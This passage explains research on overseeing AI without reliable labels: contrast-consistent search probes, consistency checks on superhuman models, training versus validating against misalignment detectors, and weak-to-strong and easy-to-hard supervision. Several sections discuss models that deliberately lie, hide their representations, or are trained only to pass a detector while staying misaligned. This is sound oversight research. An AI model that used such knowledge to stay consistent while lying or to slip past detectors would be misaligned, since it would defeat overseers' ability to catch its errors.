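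This result was encouraging, but it didn't show that CCS could catch a lie. A list of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd ones, so the unusual text itself may have disrupted the model's answers. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. CCS held up well with activations from the first half of the network, which processes the question. With activations from the second half, which generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as steeply as that of the prompted answers.

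Other tests suggested that CCS had found something more general than quirks of individual datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately on each one. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to train a fairly accurate probe.

It is less clear how much the rules of logic contributed to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which took the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair and found the direction in which these differences varied most. This method has no consistency term, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy. In 2025, Schouten and Bloem tested the terms of the CCS loss separately, using a newer model and five datasets that suit CCS. The confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for the consistency term alone.

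Their explanation is that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. The two statements in a well-made contrast pair differ in little besides truth, so truth tends to be one of those directions. Much of CCS's accuracy therefore comes from constructing the pairs carefully, and its accuracy becomes erratic when the pairs don't isolate one difference. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 random starting points, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

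### Finding a superhuman model's beliefs

Burns did not expect CCS, as published, to find what a superhuman model believes. (He used "believes" loosely, for whatever the model internally represents as true.) A model trained on human text will presumably still represent what people would say, and people's opinions can obey the rule about negations just as well as the truth does. He thought that further unlabeled tests could deal with this, if four hypotheses held:

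1. The model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that obey the rules of logic as truth does.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. One of them is what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

Burns expected a model to have few truth-like features because most of the possible ones would rarely help it predict text. Tracking whether a claim is true, or whether people think it is, might often be useful, but tracking whether Bill Gates thinks so seldom would be. Burns guessed that there would be two to eight candidates, so identifying the right one would take one to three bits of information. Even with 1,024 candidates, it would take only ten bits.

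One reader replied with a toy case in which the number is far larger. Suppose a model stores each fact on its own axis, with the fact at one end and its negation at the other. A direction can then combine the axes with any choice of signs and still treat every statement and its negation as opposites. Three facts allow eight such directions, only one of which is right about all three, and 100 facts allow 2¹⁰⁰. The reader didn't think real models work quite like this, but suspected they might store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party believes and the other doesn't, and that these groups could be combined in the same way. Another reader objected that a network of limited size can compute only a limited number of features. That is true, but CCS looks for directions that score well, and a direction can score well even if the network never uses it.

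Burns suggested finding all the candidates by running CCS repeatedly. Each time, researchers would search for a feature that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with those already found, until none are left.

The claim that a model's own beliefs would be among them rests on a thought experiment. A superhuman model is given a list of very hard questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. A good enough predictor should continue with another correct answer, if it can produce one. To do that, it has to detect that the text comes from a source that answers such questions correctly, which requires it to represent whether the answers are true. Burns put the probability that superhuman models would represent truth in this way at about 75–80%. Most of that probability came from the proviso that, if this didn't happen by itself,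 developers could bring it about with a suitable prompt or a change in training.

Burns proposed a test for picking out the right candidate. If two features remain, "what humans would say" and "what the model believes", researchers can try both on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The human feature should give something close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be a confident yes or no. Researchers don't need to know the right answers, only which questions people can't answer, which is much easier to find out.

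This test is ingenious, but it needs probes that are unsure when they should be, and CCS trains probes to be confident. In the example above, an undecided probe had five times the loss of one whose answer was "probably yes". Burns and colleagues listed better-calibrated probabilities as an improvement still to be made. More recent methods have a similar problem. Canavan and colleagues found that the prompting and probing methods they studied were often overconfident on normative questions, which ask about values and may have no correct answer. A probe for human opinion could be just as overconfident about things that people know nothing about, and it would then look like a probe for the model's own beliefs.

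Burns also gave a rough sketch of how to tell a model's own belief from its representation of what a misaligned AI would say, if researchers had found both without knowing which is which. The misaligned AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns supposed that it would have to lie deliberately, so the model's activations while simulating it should contain some trace of when it is lying. Researchers could try to predict the disagreements from each set of activations, and the set that predicts them better would belong to the misaligned AI.

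### What Burns left open, and what became of CCS

Burns acknowledged that the paper did not show that a future model will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer, or that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense. It also did not show that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge, which he thought the field lacked good ways to test, and it did not address how to distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say. He described CCS as a prototype that still sometimes did no better than chance.

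He also assumed throughout that the model is not actively deceptive, by which he meant that it doesn't try to obscure its own representations. The paper had not tested CCS on models that lie on purpose, citing the lack of a known suitable experimental setup. The assumption is a large one for a method central to overseeing superhuman AI, since a model that hides what it knows is one of the main things overseers would want to catch.

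A superhuman model might not connect its knowledge to language. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games at a superhuman level, has concepts it never had to put into words. A probe that reads the model's activations on the sentence "this move wins" can find an answer only if the model works out whether the sentence is true while processing it. Burns considered this one of the more serious problems, along with the difficulty of distinguishing the model's beliefs from human beliefs.

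The paper attracted a lot of attention from alignment researchers, including the team at OpenAI that Burns later joined. About a year later, a detailed review of his essay on the forum where it appeared credited him with trying the idea when others were sceptical and showing that simple techniques could make progress. But the reviewer concluded that plain CCS did not look like a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. It could pick up other prominent features, and the contrast pairs seemed to matter more than the consistency loss. The reviewer also thought that a fairer baseline would noticeably reduce the paper's headline numbers, but that the results would broadly hold. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who had tried to apply CCS at Google DeepMind, were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised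 consistency-based methods in general.

Stronger label-free methods have since replaced CCS. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Wen and colleagues measured 63.0% accuracy for CCS and 90.9% for ICM.

Burns's argument about scaling applies to any method that works without labels, so the failings of CCS count less against it. Paul Christiano, who had co-written an influential report on eliciting latent knowledge, agreed that such methods can give better evidence about superhuman models, but thought they were useful mostly for validation. He was unsure, though, whether it was better to train on consistency and validate with labels or to do the reverse.

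## The case for consistency as a check on other methods

Overseers can train a model in some other way and use consistency only to check it. The consistency signal is then useful if it exposes some of the model's mistakes, even if it doesn't identify the right answer.

Consistency can serve as a check on other methods because a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even though agreement doesn't prove that any answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general method of testing on this asymmetry. The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives the team a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group.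 If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The tester can know this without being able to judge either one, so the method still works when the model knows far more about football than any person does.

A contradiction proves an error only if the consistency rule holds. A reworded question may describe a slightly different event, so two different answers could both be correct. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand and still thought they might have missed a few that changed the meaning. The rule can also fail for forecasts that people act on, because a forecast can change the outcome, and two forecasts made separately may then be about different futures.

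### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test superhuman models, which were rare outside games in 2023, so they started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings across seven rotations and reflections. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions. In 0.09%, or about 180 positions, they differed by more than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win. An amateur can see that at least one of those ratings must be badly wrong without being able to tell which.

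Giving Leela more time to search made it more consistent, but only slowly. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to make Leela inconsistent found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues took 175 questions about future events and wrote the opposite of each, such as whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and whether half or fewer will be. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo missed this total by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 10.9%. GPT-4 improved much less on a harder test based on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. It failed 58.8% of the time, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. They took this as a sign that complicated checks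 may keep revealing errors as models improve.

The third domain was law, where the right decision is often unknowable. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the real criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked it to decide on bail. They then asked it to decide again using ten altered versions of each record, each better or worse than the original. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

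None of these figures is an error rate, and as Fluri and colleagues write, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". The bail test produced few contradictions, probably because each record contained only a handful of facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them. A model can apply such a rule consistently even if the rule is bad law.

### What a pass is worth

An answer that passes a consistency check might be more likely to be true, though passing doesn't prove it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They ran forecasters built on eight language models through ten kinds of check, using questions whose answers had since become known.

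The relation was strong for some checks and absent for others. One of the best checks tested whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equals the chance of both. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. The negation check was much less reliable. Its correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions that the researchers generated from news articles, where forecasters that handled negation better were, if anything, slightly less accurate. For all ten checks combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

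Some of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because stronger models are better at both, and the researchers tested only a small group of forecasters. Still, the combined checks predicted accuracy better than the models' scores on a standard exam of general knowledge did. An overseer could reasonably use the checks to rank forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes, though a particular forecast can pass them and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks for this kind of ranking, on questions that resolve in 2028.

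Making a forecaster more consistent also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts until they are consistent with one another. This improved consistency on the rule used to make the adjustments, but did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or accuracy. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues had found that telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering reduced its negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but increased its failures on reworded questions from 12.5% to 17.3%. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the tests for negation and rewording, even though its answers contain no information about the events.

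The simplest consistency checks are less useful for newer models. Most of the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two measures that compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of a single event. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that AI systems competitive with expert human forecasters still often give probabilities for related events that can't all be right. They warn that moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate. They instead trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and reconcile the disagreements, which improved both consistency and accuracy.

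Training a model to forecast can reduce some kinds of contradiction while increasing others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting, scoring each contradiction by the guaranteed profit a gambler could make from it. The score fell by 75% for the rule about two events both happening but rose by 46% for negation, the simplest rule.

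### Christiano and Burns on labels

In a comment on Burns's essay, Christiano gave a different reason to use unsupervised methods mainly for validation. He thought such a method would always be more likely to work if researchers also gave it whatever labels they had. Burns had left labels out partly because their mistakes would pull a probe toward human opinion. Christiano treated that danger as something to test for. He wrote that if a method performs well only with the labels, researchers should probably assume it is overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the labels instead of the truth.

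This is sound as long as the method can ignore labels that don't fit. A method that has to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, may do worse with labels than without them.

Christiano cared less about whether a method uses labels than about how simply a model represents the truth. If truth is a single direction in the activations, "answer honestly" is a simpler rule for a probe to learn than almost any way of seeming honest. Training on labels with a penalty for complexity should then find that rule, and so should a label-free search. If extracting the model's knowledge takes a long, complicated calculation, neither approach has an obvious advantage. Christiano thought it more likely than not that models would keep representing truth simply for some time past human level. But he didn't see a clear reason why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in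 human language so simply.

Burns agreed that label-free methods were mostly helpful for validation, and that many of them, such as clustering, need truth to have a simple representation. But he hoped to go further by listing enough properties of truth that only truth has them all. He didn't expect human oversight to help much with that. He added that he was arguing more against plans that rely heavily on human feedback, such as debate, than against Christiano's thinking at the time.

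They also disagreed about what the CCS results showed. Christiano found it unsurprising that a probe could compete with prompting, since a model ought to represent something close to what it is about to say. He thought the real test was how far a probe could beat prompting. Burns would have expected researchers to need labels to find even that feature. Their views were fairly close on whether superhuman models would represent truth in a usable way. Burns put the chance at 75–80% and guessed that Christiano might put it at 60%.

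Burns was less sure what using consistency for validation would mean. If researchers trained a probe on labels and then found that it obeyed the rules of logic, he thought they would learn little. That is fair for a probe that passes, but if the probe failed the check, as Leela did, the researchers would know that it was making mistakes on questions nobody could label.

### Truthful, or a very consistent liar

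One check that a model passes easily is weak evidence, so Leike proposed using many. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he describes a range of alignment techniques as ways of testing whether a model's claims fit with something else:

- **Task decomposition:** the model's work on a whole task should match the result of doing the parts separately and putting them together.
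- **Critiques and explanations:** its behavior should fit what the same model says when people ask it to explain or criticize that behavior.
- **Cross-examination:** it should give the same answer to differently worded questions, especially if it can't pass information from one conversation to another.
- **Weak-to-strong copies:** its claims should agree with those of copies trained to generalize from human labels.
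- **Interpretability:** its claims should fit what people understand of its internal workings.
- **Logic and probability:** its statements should obey the rules that it and its overseers accept.
- **Broad principles:** it should act in line with its own reading of general instructions, such as "love humanity".

Leike argued that a model that passes every check is either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". Lying consistently is hard because the model has to work out what each question might reveal and give answers that match, including in conversations it can't remember. One reader of Burns's essay made the related point that people seem to find it much easier to tell the truth consistently than to describe an equally complicated fiction without contradicting themselves. Each new check raises the ability a model needs to lie consistently, and overseers only have to raise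 it above the ability of their best models.

That level has to keep rising as models improve. A more basic problem is that Leike's two possibilities leave out a model that is mistaken but not lying. The model that learned the wrong opening date for a bridge from guidebooks gives answers that match its activations and stay the same however people word the question. Such a model needs no special ability to pass, so making the checks more demanding doesn't help.

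As with the ten studies of scheming, many checks give less protection if they miss the same errors. Suppose true answers always pass and a false answer usually has a 50% chance of passing any one check. The table shows the share of false answers that pass every check under three assumptions. In the last column, one false answer in ten comes from a misconception that no check can detect, and the rest pass or fail each check independently.

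| Number of checks | Independent checks | All checks miss the same errors | One false answer in ten passes every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 50% | 10.0% |

The last column is probably the most realistic. The first few checks remove most careless errors, and after ten checks about 99% of the remaining false answers come from the misconception. Another ten checks would make almost no difference, but one piece of outside evidence might settle whether an answer is true.

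Leike's checks are varied enough to make lying difficult, but their variety gives much less protection against a shared misconception. Decomposition, critiques, cross-examination and logic all rely on the same model's answers, so they will tend to miss anything it consistently gets wrong. Copies trained on human labels may repeat common human mistakes. Interpretability uses a different kind of evidence, but it shows what the model represents as true, which may be false.

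### Checks kept out of training

Overseers who have a good check may be tempted to train the model to pass it. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) explains with a worked example why such training can destroy the check's value as evidence.

Suppose one training method in ten produces an aligned model. Developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

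Suppose the developers penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change without removing the misalignment. Nearly every model will then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned will fall back to about 10%. If the developers instead run the test only after training, discard any model that fails and start again with another method, the 50% figure still holds.

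MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who both use the translation of "I want a million pounds" as their test. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it, so the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so he ends up paying the first passer-by who looks up the translation.

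Holding a test back is expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The benefit depends on having a good test and a reasonable number of aligned models. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter pointed out that the training methods may also succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. If they all fail, there is no good model for a test to pick out.

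Developers also usually look at how the last model scored before choosing their next method, so the test influences the model even if it is never part of training. MacDermott thinks this causes far less overfitting than direct training does, and cites ordinary machine learning, where developers routinely reuse validation tests. But a test that developers consult after every change is less independent than one they use once.

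*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues against treating training and validation as entirely separate. Some signals of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for validation. The choice affects both how well developers can measure alignment and how often they have to retrain.

Extending MacDermott's example to two independent tests of the same quality illustrates the trade-off. If the developers keep both tests out of training, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, but they will need to train about eleven models to get one. Suppose they train on one test instead, and this raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%. A model that passes the other test then has a 79% chance of being aligned, and they need to train only about three. That might be worthwhile. But if training on the first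 test merely hid the misalignment, a model that passes the other test has only a 50% chance of being aligned, and the score on the first test will look equally good in both cases.

A failed consistency check, unlike MacDermott's test, is as informative after training as before, because a contradiction proves an error however the developers trained the model. Training can make passes less informative, however, if it makes contradictions rarer without making errors rarer, for example by teaching the model to repeat the same mistake every time.

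For passing a consistency check to remain informative, overseers would need to keep whole kinds of check out of training, since a model trained on the rule for negation may well follow it on new questions too. The forecasting results suggest that this could work. When Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more consistent on one rule, it didn't reliably improve on the others, so a model that had learned only to satisfy the training checks might still fail the withheld ones. New checks are also fairly easy to produce, because nobody has to know the answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model generate checks that the first is likely to fail. They propose this for training, but overseers could also do it afterwards with rules that weren't used in training.

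All of this assumes that training a model against one check doesn't make the others less effective. A commenter on a related discussion proposed testing this directly by training a model against one of several methods for detecting misbehavior, then measuring how much worse the other methods become at finding the misbehavior that remains.

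## The case for combining unlabeled signals with weak or easy labels

Overseers will usually have some labels, even if many are wrong or cover only easy questions. A third view of label-free supervision is that overseers should train models on these labels and use unlabeled signals to make up for the labels' faults. The best-known evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiment, whose most successful method trained a model partly on a weaker supervisor's labels and partly on the model's own predictions.

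### How the experiment worked

OpenAI's researchers used a small language model in place of a human supervisor and followed the same steps for each task:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to some of the questions and had it answer others. Its answers became the weak labels.
2. They trained a larger model, called the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They took this copy's accuracy, called the ceiling, as a measure of everything the large model knew about the task.

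They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero, and one less accurate than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are. If the large model in this example would have scored 70% without any training, the weak labels added only two points out of a possible ten. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures progress from the untrained model's accuracy instead, which would give 20% here rather than 60%. The choice of baseline matters in practice, because on chess puzzles some of OpenAI's students with very weak supervisors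 did worse than the same model had done untrained.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of yes-no language questions | Above 20% even for very large gaps between supervisor and student, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
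| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Intermediate models, each trained on the previous one's labels |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on unlabeled text |

The last task is the closest to how developers train real assistants, and it had the worst results.

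The researchers attribute the successes to relevant knowledge the student already has, which the labels only need to bring out. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity for copying. But human errors may be easier to copy, because future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and should predict people's mistakes much better than GPT-4 could predict a small model's.

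The language tasks were also artificially easy because similar questions, along with their answers, had probably appeared in the pretraining data. To test a case without this advantage, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a vision model pretrained on unlabeled images. Accuracy was 56.6% for AlexNet, 64.2% for the student and 74.9% for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of about 42%.

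### A loss that is partly label-free

Plain training rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor, so the student eventually starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, PGR was about 15 percentage points lower at the end of training than at the best stopping point. Overseers couldn't find that point without the correct answers.

OpenAI's remedy was to let the student's own prediction form part of the label. The auxiliary confidence loss, as the researchers called it, is

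L = CE(f, (1 − α) f_w + α f̂)

Here f and f_w are the probabilities that the student and the supervisor assign to "yes", and the "hardened" prediction f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when f matches the target, the mixture in the second argument. The weight α is the share of the target that comes from the student. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

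Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, so its label is "probably no". The student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. The target then depends on α as follows:

| α | Target | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | Probably no |
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 | Leaning no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | Probably yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 | Probably yes |

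Plain training would keep pulling the student from 0.8 toward the weak label's 0.3. With α at 0.75, the mixture reverses the label and leaves the student close to 0.8.

Once α is above one half, the student's rounded answer always decides which side of 50% the target falls on, and the weak label only affects how far the target is from 50%. Weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, while α is small and the student is learning what the task is. After that, the student trains largely on its own answers, which require no labels. The loss is more like the confidence term in CCS than a consistency check, because it doesn't compare answers to related questions.

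The method does use one piece of outside information, the share of examples that should count as "yes". The researchers set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch did, which was right for their datasets because they had balanced them. A real overseer may not know the right share. Setting the cutoff this way usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

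With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Later tests on open models were also less favorable. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found the loss "not particularly effective" with an 8-billion-parameter student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter student. The loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions, but on BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, leaving the student at 62.2% accuracy, below GPT-2's 64.9%.

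A likely reason is that, once α has risen, the loss reinforces whichever answer the student already favors. This protects the student's correct answers from the supervisor's errors if it has mostly learned the task by then, but otherwise makes its mistakes harder to correct.

### Unlabeled text and rephrased questions

For reward modeling, OpenAI's researchers got their best result by training the student on relevant unlabeled text before training it on weak labels. Their data consisted of conversations, each with two or more possible replies and a record of which one people preferred. They removed the preferences and trained the student to predict the text of every reply, including those that people had ranked worst. This "generative finetuning" raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they also gave the ceiling model the extra training.

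Reading the replies was meant to make the difference between good and bad ones more salient to the student. Similarly, in earlier work, a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent strongly whether each review was positive. But the gain may be somewhat inflated, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the text may have contained information about good answers that a real overseer wouldn't have.

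Enforcing consistency was less successful. The researchers had the student rephrase each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently. They saw no improvement on the language datasets they tried. They had not tuned the method carefully, so it could still work, but it may fail because a student that has learned to imitate its supervisor can give the same wrong answer to both versions.

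### Training on easy questions

Imitation of errors is much less of a problem in easy-to-hard training, where people label only the questions they can answer.

In an appendix, OpenAI's researchers tested this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff that varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. Training raised average accuracy across all puzzles, often including gains on those rated up to 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, though, the models did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. The researchers also tested models on language tasks, counting a question as harder if only larger models could answer it. Adding harder training questions generally improved accuracy, although large models trained on easy questions often did well.

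Hase and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took school and college questions in science and mathematics, along with general trivia, and sorted them by measures such as grade level and number of reasoning steps. They showed Llama-2-70b about ten worked examples, either easy or hard, and tested it on hard questions. Their measure was the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

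Each term is the model's accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples usually gave most of the improvement that hard ones did. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is, and don't think that ten examples taught it any college science.

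This would make easy labels better value, since hard ones cost more and contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions gave better results on college science questions than training on hard ones if people mislabel 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The advantage weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. On college questions, SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions people can't answer reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific problems.

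In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed using easy labels to train an evaluator instead of the model that writes the answers. They reasoned that judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so the ability to judge might carry over better to harder problems. They trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to score attempted solutions at all levels, including 4 and 5.

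In one version, the model writes many solutions to a problem, an evaluator trained on easy labels scores them, and a vote weighted by those scores decides the final answer. This combines the evaluator's scores with an unlabeled signal, the agreement between the model's own solutions. It beat a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on the harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels.

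The evaluator was less helpful as a reward for training. Sun and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on both easy and hard problems, with no labels for the hard ones. Accuracy on the whole test rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best for a model trained with labels at every level. But most of the gain came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more correct answers out of roughly 260.

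### Easy-to-hard results since 2025

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue that this earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. They measured each question's difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models, using a statistical method that exam boards apply to students. They then divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels widened, and at large gaps accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model.

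Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that, on most datasets, how hard a question is for people has almost no correlation with how hard it is for models. A set of "hard" questions chosen by grade level therefore includes many that are easy for a model, and doing well on those requires little generalization. Kordi and colleagues also started with models already trained to follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which had more to gain from a few examples of any kind.

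A question's difficulty for people determines whether they can label it, and its difficulty for the model seems to determine how well training on easy labels generalizes to it. Easy labels should therefore work best on questions that people can't answer but the model can answer easily. They are less promising for questions at the limit of the model's ability, which might make up much of an automated researcher's work.

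Studies of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also disagree. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones, while models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones. In *POPE* (2026), adding easy problems to a set of hard ones sped up learning at first, but the model eventually solved fewer of the hard problems than a model trained on those alone.

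*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training only on simple planning problems improved results on longer ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised finetuning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) partly explains this with experiments on synthetic tasks. Models needed simple examples to learn to solve complex ones, but training on very simple examples alone failed.

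These studies mostly test whether a model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This is harder than bringing out what it already knows, so the negative results are less damaging to easy-to-hard supervision than they first appear. They still suggest that overseers should label questions as close as possible to the limit of what people can judge.

Adding an unlabeled stage may also help. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with labels for an easy portion of the data, about 10%, and continues with several rounds of "self-evolution". The method improved mathematics results by 3.5% to 12.1%, depending on the model, and outperformed the fully supervised and fully unsupervised methods it was compared with.

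### What each kind of information supplies

The argument for combining signals is that their faults differ. Suppose an overseer wants a model to identify security holes in large programs:

| Source | In this example | What it supplies | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labels | Hurried reviewers mark large programs as secure or insecure | The right task on the right programs | The model learns the reviewers' mistakes |
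| Easy labels | The reviewers mark ten-line programs | Correct answers | The model learns to find only the holes that occur in short programs |
| Unlabeled signals | The model sorts large programs into two groups that fit together well | Information about hard cases, without human errors in the labels | The model sorts the programs by something else, such as how tidy they are |

Weak labels can help identify which concept an unlabeled method has found, even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose the method has found two candidate concepts, "secure" and "tidy", without identifying which is which. They agree on 800 of 1,000 programs and differ on the other 200. If reviewers who label programs as secure or not are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes at random, about 140 of their labels on those 200 programs will match "secure" and about 60 will match "tidy", so the overseer can easily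 pick the right concept.

Suppose the reviewers are right about all 800 programs on which the concepts agree, but judge 150 of the other 200 by tidiness. Their accuracy is 85%, much better than before, but on the 200 programs where the concepts differ, their labels favor the wrong concept by 150 to 50. The pattern of the errors matters more here than their number. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiments with artificial errors, students seemed to generalize better when their supervisor's mistakes were harder to imitate.

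A few easy labels could solve the overseer's problem in this second case. Reviewers can tell that a ten-line program is insecure however tidy it looks, so the overseer could use a small set of short, tidy, insecure programs to distinguish the model's concept of security from its concept of tidiness. This works only if the model's concept of security is the same for short and long programs.

A combination may still lack the information the overseer needs. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that if the original model and the weak labels are both biased, mixing them generally won't lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Easy labels can also fail in the same way as unlabeled signals. In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, both kinds of method tended to follow the most salient feature, whether or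 not that feature was truth.

### When to ignore weak labels

If a student already knows the answer to a question, a weak label can only match that answer or differ from it, so an overseer might do better to use weak labels selectively. ICM is the extreme case, because it discards all of them.

The simplest form of selection is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. OpenAI's researchers tried keeping the top 5% to 20%. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but made no difference once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

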